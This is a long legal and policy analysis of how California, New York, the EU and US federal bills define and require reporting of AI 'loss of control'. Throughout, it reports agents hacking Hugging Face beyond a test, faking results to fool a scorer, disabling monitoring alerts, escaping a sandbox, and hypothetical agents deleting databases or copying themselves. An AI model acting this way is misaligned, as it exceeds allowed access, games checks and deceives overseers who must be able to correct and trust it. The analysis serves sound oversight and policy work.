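The most detailed recent case that the risk is low comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. It also argues that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop milder misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because monitoring that raises an alarm the next day is useless against irreversible harm. Anthropic now rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

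*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. The outside reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

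METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the chance of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which agents run inside the company without its knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

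A model's limited capability protects the public even if nobody understands the model's aims. But every developer is trying to make its models more capable, and evaluators are finding it harder to measure their limits. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of its abilities.

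## How California and New York turned the concern into law

Much of what outsiders know about how well AI companies control their models comes from documents that the companies chose to publish. California has twice tried to change this. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take care to prevent a disaster. SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, mostly requires them to disclose how they manage the risk. New York made the same shift toward disclosure within a year, in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Legislators passed a bill much like SB 1047, and the governor signed it only after they agreed to replace most of it with the text of SB 53.

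### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom applied to "covered models", which had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the cost condition would have stayed, adjusted for inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a future model that was just as capable but cheap to train.

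Developers had to guard against "critical harms", most of which involved weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The clause closest to loss of control covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It applied only if the same conduct by a human would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

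An earlier draft referred to a model "autonomously engaging in conduct" that would be a serious or violent felony, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final clause instead used "limited human oversight", which describes the people around the model rather than the model itself. If a criminal tells an agent to empty thousands of bank accounts and then goes to bed, the user has not lost control of the agent, but nobody is supervising it. The final clause would have applied if the losses were large enough, so it covered some misuse as well as loss of control.

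The draft had also specified that the imagined human had "the requisite mental state" for the crime, so a court would have had to decide what a person who did the same thing as the model would have been thinking. The final text left those words out.

The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Taken alone, those words cover every agent that cheats on a task. The only further requirement was that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt.

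If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, assuming its models were large enough to be covered. The June 27 alert, when staff found agents using a message board they were not supposed to have, is a harder case. The 72 hours for reporting would have started once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that a safety incident had occurred. If the alert was enough, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by June 30, ten days before an agent found the leaked credentials. But the on-call staff did not think the alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it.

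The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to keep models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is the standard in ordinary negligence law, under which a company must do what a careful company in its position would do, but isn't automatically at fault when something goes wrong. The earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, which is closer to a promise about the result.

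To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could not have defended itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

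The bill also barred developers from releasing a model, or using it commercially, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running its hacking test. Before training a model, developers had to meet other requirements, including security measures, a written protocol and the ability to shut the model down. From 2026, they would also have needed an independent audit every year.

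If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to change the company's conduct.

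The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved it the next day.

### Newsom's veto and the report that followed

Newsom didn't dispute the danger in his veto message, which is quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role.

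He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model doing something basic would face the same strict standards. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about what they can do and how fast that is changing.

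The objection about size is reasonable, because training computation is only a rough guide to danger. The objection about use is stronger for misuse and bad automated decisions than for loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that served no customers, so a law based on where companies deploy their models might not have covered the attack.

Newsom then appointed a working group to supply the evidence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on June 17, 2025, did not endorse any bill but recommended that developers disclose more about their risks and safeguards. It compared AI developers, who know more than anyone else about the dangers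 of their own products, with the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

Two other recommendations directly concern loss of control. The group warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight, so it recommended monitoring internal testing as well as released products. It also proposed an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, to gather evidence before a disaster.

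### How SB 53 became narrower

When the Senate first passed SB 53, by 37 votes to 0, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025, after the working group's report. Comparing the Assembly committee's July and September analyses of the bill shows how much legislators then removed to satisfy opponents.

In July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required reports of any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and of a loss of control that damaged property even if nobody was hurt. The committee's amendments added independent audits from 2030. By September, according to the committee, legislators had dropped the audits and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they had caused actual harm. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from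 $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

A few changes made the bill stricter. The July text set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered it to more than 50. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

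Newsom's main complaints about SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, the law he signed. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it does not distinguish between high-risk and basic uses. But SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered at least as much as the choice of targets. One concession to his concern about model size is that a state department must recommend each year whether the Legislature should update the definitions.

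### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must be doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
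- committing a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The second item derives from SB 1047's clause on limited oversight but is narrower. A supervisor who glances at an agent's work once a day gives it limited oversight, but a company could argue that even this is "meaningful", especially if the supervisor could have stopped the agent.

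The third item is SB 53's most direct statement of the loss-of-control concern, but the law does not define it. "Evading" suggests that the model does something to escape, which would exclude a case where a society depends so heavily on obedient AI systems that it can't switch them off. The law also does not specify how much evasion is enough, so the word could apply to a model that ignores one instruction or to one that copies itself to a computer nobody can find.

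The word "or" creates another puzzle, because a model's developer and its user may want different things. If a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its developer's safety rules, the chatbot has evaded the developer's control by obeying the user. Most specialists would call that misuse, but the law's wording seems to cover it.

The high threshold for harm limits how much these ambiguities matter in court, because any dispute would be about a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. They matter more inside the companies, because developers have to assess catastrophic risks in advance. A developer that reads "evading" narrowly could test only for dramatic escapes, and not for an agent that quietly disables its own monitoring.

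The final law counts only harm "in a single incident", while the July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final law, a model that caused a million small losses on separate occasions would not pose a catastrophic risk, however large the total. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a loss of property, and the law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

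### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
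4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behavior.

The third kind applies only if someone is injured, though one injury is enough. If an agent running a warehouse robot went out of control and broke a worker's finger, the developer would have to report it. If an agent escaped and stole $900 million without injuring anyone, the third kind would not clearly apply, and neither would the second, because the loss is below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the theft only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

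Even the warehouse case depends on what "loss of control" means, and the law does not define that phrase either. Under the international expert definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, so a robot that someone switched off within a minute would not qualify. A developer using that definition would have almost nothing to report. The Legislature did instruct courts to interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favors a broader reading. Still, the developer decides first whether to report. Members of the public can file reports too, but often nobody outside the company knows that anything has happened.

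Only the fourth kind clearly covers conduct before anyone is harmed. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls it a world first and gives an example. A developer puts controls on a model to stop it from helping with bioweapons, then during routine testing catches the model lying about how well those controls work. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

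That last condition, which was not in the July draft, makes the clause much harder to apply. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, some of OpenAI's agents faked commands and results to fool the automated scorer. The exception for tests probably would not protect OpenAI, because its test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that small trial fakes did not materially increase the risk of a disaster. Neither argument is unreasonable, so a careful lawyer could advise the company that it had no duty to report.

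The law needs some filter, because the Office of Emergency Services has to review every report that developers submit. But requiring injury is a poor filter, because whether an out-of-control agent injures anyone depends partly on luck and on what it is connected to. The requirement also excludes most near misses, which are the most useful incidents for preventing a disaster.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

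### Frameworks, internal use and penalties

SB 53 relies more on publication than on incident reports. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, such as "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any particular test.

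The company must, however, follow the framework it has published. The attorney general can now enforce what used to be a voluntary safety policy, even if no one has been injured. If a framework required staff to stop a test when agents broke out of their sandboxes, and staff let the test continue, the company could be in violation even though the incident itself was not reportable. The weakness is that the company writes its own commitments, so it has an incentive to keep them vague. It can also change them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

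Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. But a model counts as deployed only when outsiders can use it, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. For models like this, the law relies on summaries of internal-use risk assessments, which large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July draft would have made companies publish these assessments, but under the final law the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

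Employees might reveal what the summaries leave out. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed strange traffic while repairing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

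Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for any violation is at most $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

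SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, as Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasized. A company that publishes an honest framework, follows it and reports on time has complied with the act even if its model then causes a catastrophe, so victims would have to sue under other laws.

### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept much of what California had dropped. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers also had to describe how they tested whether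 a model could evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of a safety incident was close to SB 1047's. It included autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. Distillation can give a cheap model many of the abilities of an expensive one, so covering these models partly answered Newsom's worry about dangerous small models. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

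Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

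The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text and copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Hochul had complained about specificity, but the bill does not define "loss of control" or "evading the control". The legislature also copied California's finding about catastrophic risks but left out the end of the sentence, which gives loss of control as an example.

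The table compares what each text required when a model acted outside human control. It leaves out the separate clause on deceiving the developer, which is in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the signed law and the amended RAISE Act.

| Text | What developers had to report | Was injury necessary? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Behavior no user requested that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% |
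| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Loss of control causing death, injury or damage to money or property rights | No, property damage was enough | 15 days | Not yet set |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Yes | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 | Behavior no user requested, with demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
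| RAISE Act, amended in 2026 | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's amended law is stricter than California's in a few ways. Its 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed this. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the state's cost of running the program. But the law has no whistleblower protections.

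The most important difference may be that New York gave a regulator, the Department of Financial Services, the power to make rules. The department may be able to explain what "loss of control" means without new legislation, but it could not remove the requirement for death or injury, because that is in the statute.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so nearly all the practical experience with these laws comes from California. The public can't yet judge how well the reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

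California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued the company in November.

The suit appears to rest mainly on older laws, but some of the conduct it describes comes closer to meeting SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face break-in did. Boone reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. SB 53 prohibits some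 such statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or the company's own framework.

The federal government has tried to limit state laws like these. In November 2025, members of Congress proposed adding a provision to the annual defense bill that would have overridden state laws on the risks of AI. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Congress later passed the defense bill without the provision. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after the order (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

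An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Under both states' laws, if the federal government created a reporting system at least as strict as the state's, the state could let developers follow the federal rules instead. A developer that then broke those rules would also be violating state law.

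## How European rules and US federal bills define loss of control

SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require developers to report a "loss of control", but neither defines the term. The European Union has a definition, and two bills in the US Congress propose others. These definitions differ even on whether an AI agent that ignores a single instruction is out of control.

### The EU's definition

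*Recital 110*, a paragraph in the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, describes the "systemic risks" of general-purpose AI models. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but impose no duties.

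The duties are in Article 55, which applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that use them. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Another part of the preamble, *Recital 114*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that developers should test a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, and should include adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

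Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

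Because of the word "or", losing any one of the three abilities counts as loss of control. People who can switch a model off at any moment have still lost control of it if they can't rely on it to follow directions. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led, counts only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The Code has no such condition. Stix and colleagues point out that a coding agent that wipes a database against instructions meets the Code's definition but not the report's.

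That reading may be too broad. Under the Code, developers are to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the risk fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. One company's lost database hardly has a significant impact on the EU market. It makes more sense to treat the deletion as evidence about the risk, and the developer then has to take that evidence into account.

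The word "humans" also makes the definition hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can shut down every copy of such a model, so humans have arguably lost one of the three abilities even if the model is perfectly obedient. The Code partly reflects this problem. It lists the way a model is released as a possible source of risk, and one of its suggested safeguards is to withhold the weights at first.

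### What the Code asks of developers

A developer that signs the Code must treat loss of control as a systemic risk of its most advanced models, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It can't decide that the risk doesn't apply. It has to write scenarios of how people might lose control, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some tests must be open-ended so that they might reveal unexpected behavior, and outside evaluators must normally run tests too.

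The developer then defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached. It might set one tier at disabling a monitor during a test and the next at copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there. The developer also has to explain which safeguards each tier requires and leave a safety margin, in case the tests underestimated the model or the model gets around a safeguard.

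Under the Code, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. SB 53 has no such rule. The Code's weakness is that developers choose their own tiers and apply them to their own models, but they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and a detailed justification for proceeding.

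The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Loss of control isn't on the list, so an agent that defies its operators without causing any of the listed results doesn't trigger a deadline. But the five-day category explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody is hurt. The Code also directs developers to track near misses, defined as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A developer may have to review its whole framework after a near miss.

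### Human oversight is a separate duty

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or help run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them, for example with a stop button. These people should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

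High risk in this sense depends on what a system is used for, while systemic risk depends mostly on how capable the underlying model is. A simple program that ranks job applicants needs human oversight under Article 14, even though it has no ability to escape human control. A powerful research model may have no high-risk use, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it. Article 14 is also written on the assumption that people will be able to stop the system, whereas the Code requires developers to consider whether a model might resist being stopped.

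### How enforcement stands

The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that they do. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though the Code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

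Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have an extra year, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

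The AI Office planned to add 38 people for the work (Fortune, 2026). On August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

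In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. One of the AI Office's questions to developers was whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

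The companies may have a good defense, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the testing. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, but legislators wrote that exception for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to attack Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and that OpenAI signed a code covering a model's whole life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

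### Three federal bills

None of the three federal bills compared here has become law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The other two are House bills from July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

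Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the broadest definition. It recognizes a "loss-of-control scenario" when an AI system does any one of seven things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
3. changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
4. operates beyond the scope that people intended
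5. pursues goals that people did not intend
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the seventh item mentions harm. Each of the first six is complete without that condition, and the "or" before the last item suggests that any one of them is enough. The first two therefore cover every agent that cheats on a task, and even the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests would sometimes meet the definition. A lawyer could argue, against this reading, that "otherwise" makes the first six items examples of harmful behavior too.

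The bill does not require a report of each scenario, a requirement that would make such a broad definition unworkable. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to measure how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior" (deceiving designers or operators), and attempts at any kind of incident. A company would pay at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the program or for deploying a model without taking part, but nothing for its model's disobedience. A broad definition is useful for testing because small acts of disobedience may be early signs of worse behavior.

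*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill. Its main criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill is a little stronger than that. Its ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, but the duty to participate covers anyone who has taken steps to begin a large training run, and the department could request information from them.

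Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definitions from SB 53. It lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but developers would have to report two of them even if nobody was hurt. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights. The other is "Loss of control of such model", which the bill doesn't explain. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The penalty could be up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

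The surrounding text can support either a broad or a narrow reading of this clause. The next item on the list is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, which counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The loss-of-control clause has no such conditions, which suggests that it also covers minor cases and tests. But if every act of disobedience were a loss of control, the deception clause would be nearly pointless, because a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is already disobeying. This suggests that loss of control requires something more serious than disobedience, but does not establish how serious. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce power to make rules on many subjects, but its rulemaking section does not mention the meaning of "loss of control".

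Barrett and colleagues distinguish between treating loss of control as a harm in itself and as a hazard, meaning a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The FRONTIER Act fits both views because it requires a report as soon as control is lost. SB 53 requires one only after the loss of control has injured someone.

Under Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system must be pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" for a situation to count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorization, undermining monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. These examples follow the word "including", so they more naturally read as illustrations of pursuing an unintended goal than as alternatives to that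 requirement.

This definition depends on which goal the system pursued, which is what experiments are worst at establishing, even though it sounds more precise than the other definitions. Suppose a coding agent alters a set of tests so that its broken program passes. One engineer could say that the agent pursued its assigned goal, passing the tests, by forbidden means. Another could say that the assigned goal was a working program and that the agent pursued something else. The engineers agree on everything the agent did, but they would still disagree about whether the bill applies.

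The bill's broader category of "covered incident" avoids some of this difficulty. It includes interfering with a lawful shutdown order, hiding an action from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Operators would have to report any covered incident within 15 days, and the government could order them to act.

None of this applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and a duty to report every instance could discourage them from looking for it. But a test can also go wrong in ways nobody intended. The text is dated July 13, 2026, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

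### Four cases

Four cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, an agent deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing. In the second, criminals steal a model's weights and use the model, which obeys them, for fraud. The third is the July 2026 break-in. In the fourth, an agent copies itself to outside servers and disrupts a hospital's computers. Sixty patients are injured but none die, and engineers need a week to find and delete the copies.

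The table shows whether each case would count as a loss of control or, for SB 53, as a case the developer must report. It assumes that the models and companies are large enough for each text to apply, and that the bills have become law as written.

| Case | EU Code | SB 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted database | Probably | No | Yes | No clear answer | Probably not |
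| Stolen weights | No clear answer | Probably not | Probably | No clear answer | Probably not |
| July 2026 break-in | Yes, if the AI Act covers testing | No | Yes | Probably | No clear answer |
| Self-copying agent | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably |

The agent that deleted a company's main database disobeyed an instruction, which is enough to count as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The case also fits the literal wording of the EU Code, though a single deletion is too small to be a systemic risk. SB 53 excludes it because nobody was hurt. Whether the FRONTIER Act covers it depends on whether the Act's undefined phrase includes minor disobedience. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an unintended goal, and the agent was probably still pursuing the goal it had been given, but badly. The company could argue that its database was a "high-stakes context",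 but it would still need to identify an unintended goal. If the deletion cost $100 million, it would be a covered incident regardless of the developer's or the agent's goals.

When criminals steal a model's weights, whether control has been lost depends on whose control counts. The owner can no longer direct the stolen copy or shut it down, but the criminals can. The EU Code refers only to "humans", without saying which. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably covers the case because the model is operating beyond the scope its designers intended. The AI Kill Switch Act probably does not, since the criminals are now the model's operators and it is pursuing their goal.

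The EU Code and the FRONTIER Act both make the theft of weights reportable under a separate heading, so in practice it doesn't matter whether theft also counts as loss of control. SB 53 has a separate heading for stolen weights too, but it requires death or bodily injury, so a fraud that ruined thousands of people without physically harming anyone would not qualify. The better-drafted texts treat the case as theft, and widening "loss of control" to cover it would add nothing.

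In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents ignored the limits of their task, and the company took more than a week to stop all the models involved. That meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition in several ways, and it also meets the EU Code's. If the AI Act covers the test, the Code would have required OpenAI to report a serious cybersecurity breach by July 25, five days after it learned that its agents were involved. The FRONTIER Act probably covers the case because its loss-of-control clause, unlike its deception clause, makes no exception for tests. A company could still argue for the narrow international definition, under which control was never lost.

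The AI Kill Switch Act is the hardest to apply. The break-in may be excluded because it began during a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, but the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit. An incident involving an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model raises the same problem. According to IAPP, the model's task was to escape from its sandbox, but it then went beyond the task and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The post might not have been part of the test.

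The bill also requires the goal to be unintended, which is a second obstacle. According to a commentary in IT Brief UK, the agent's objective "remained unchanged throughout". METR found that the agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked, which fits that view if learning about the scorer was only a way to earn a better score. But OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit a specified flaw, not to study the scorer. A court could reasonably find the goal either intended or unintended.

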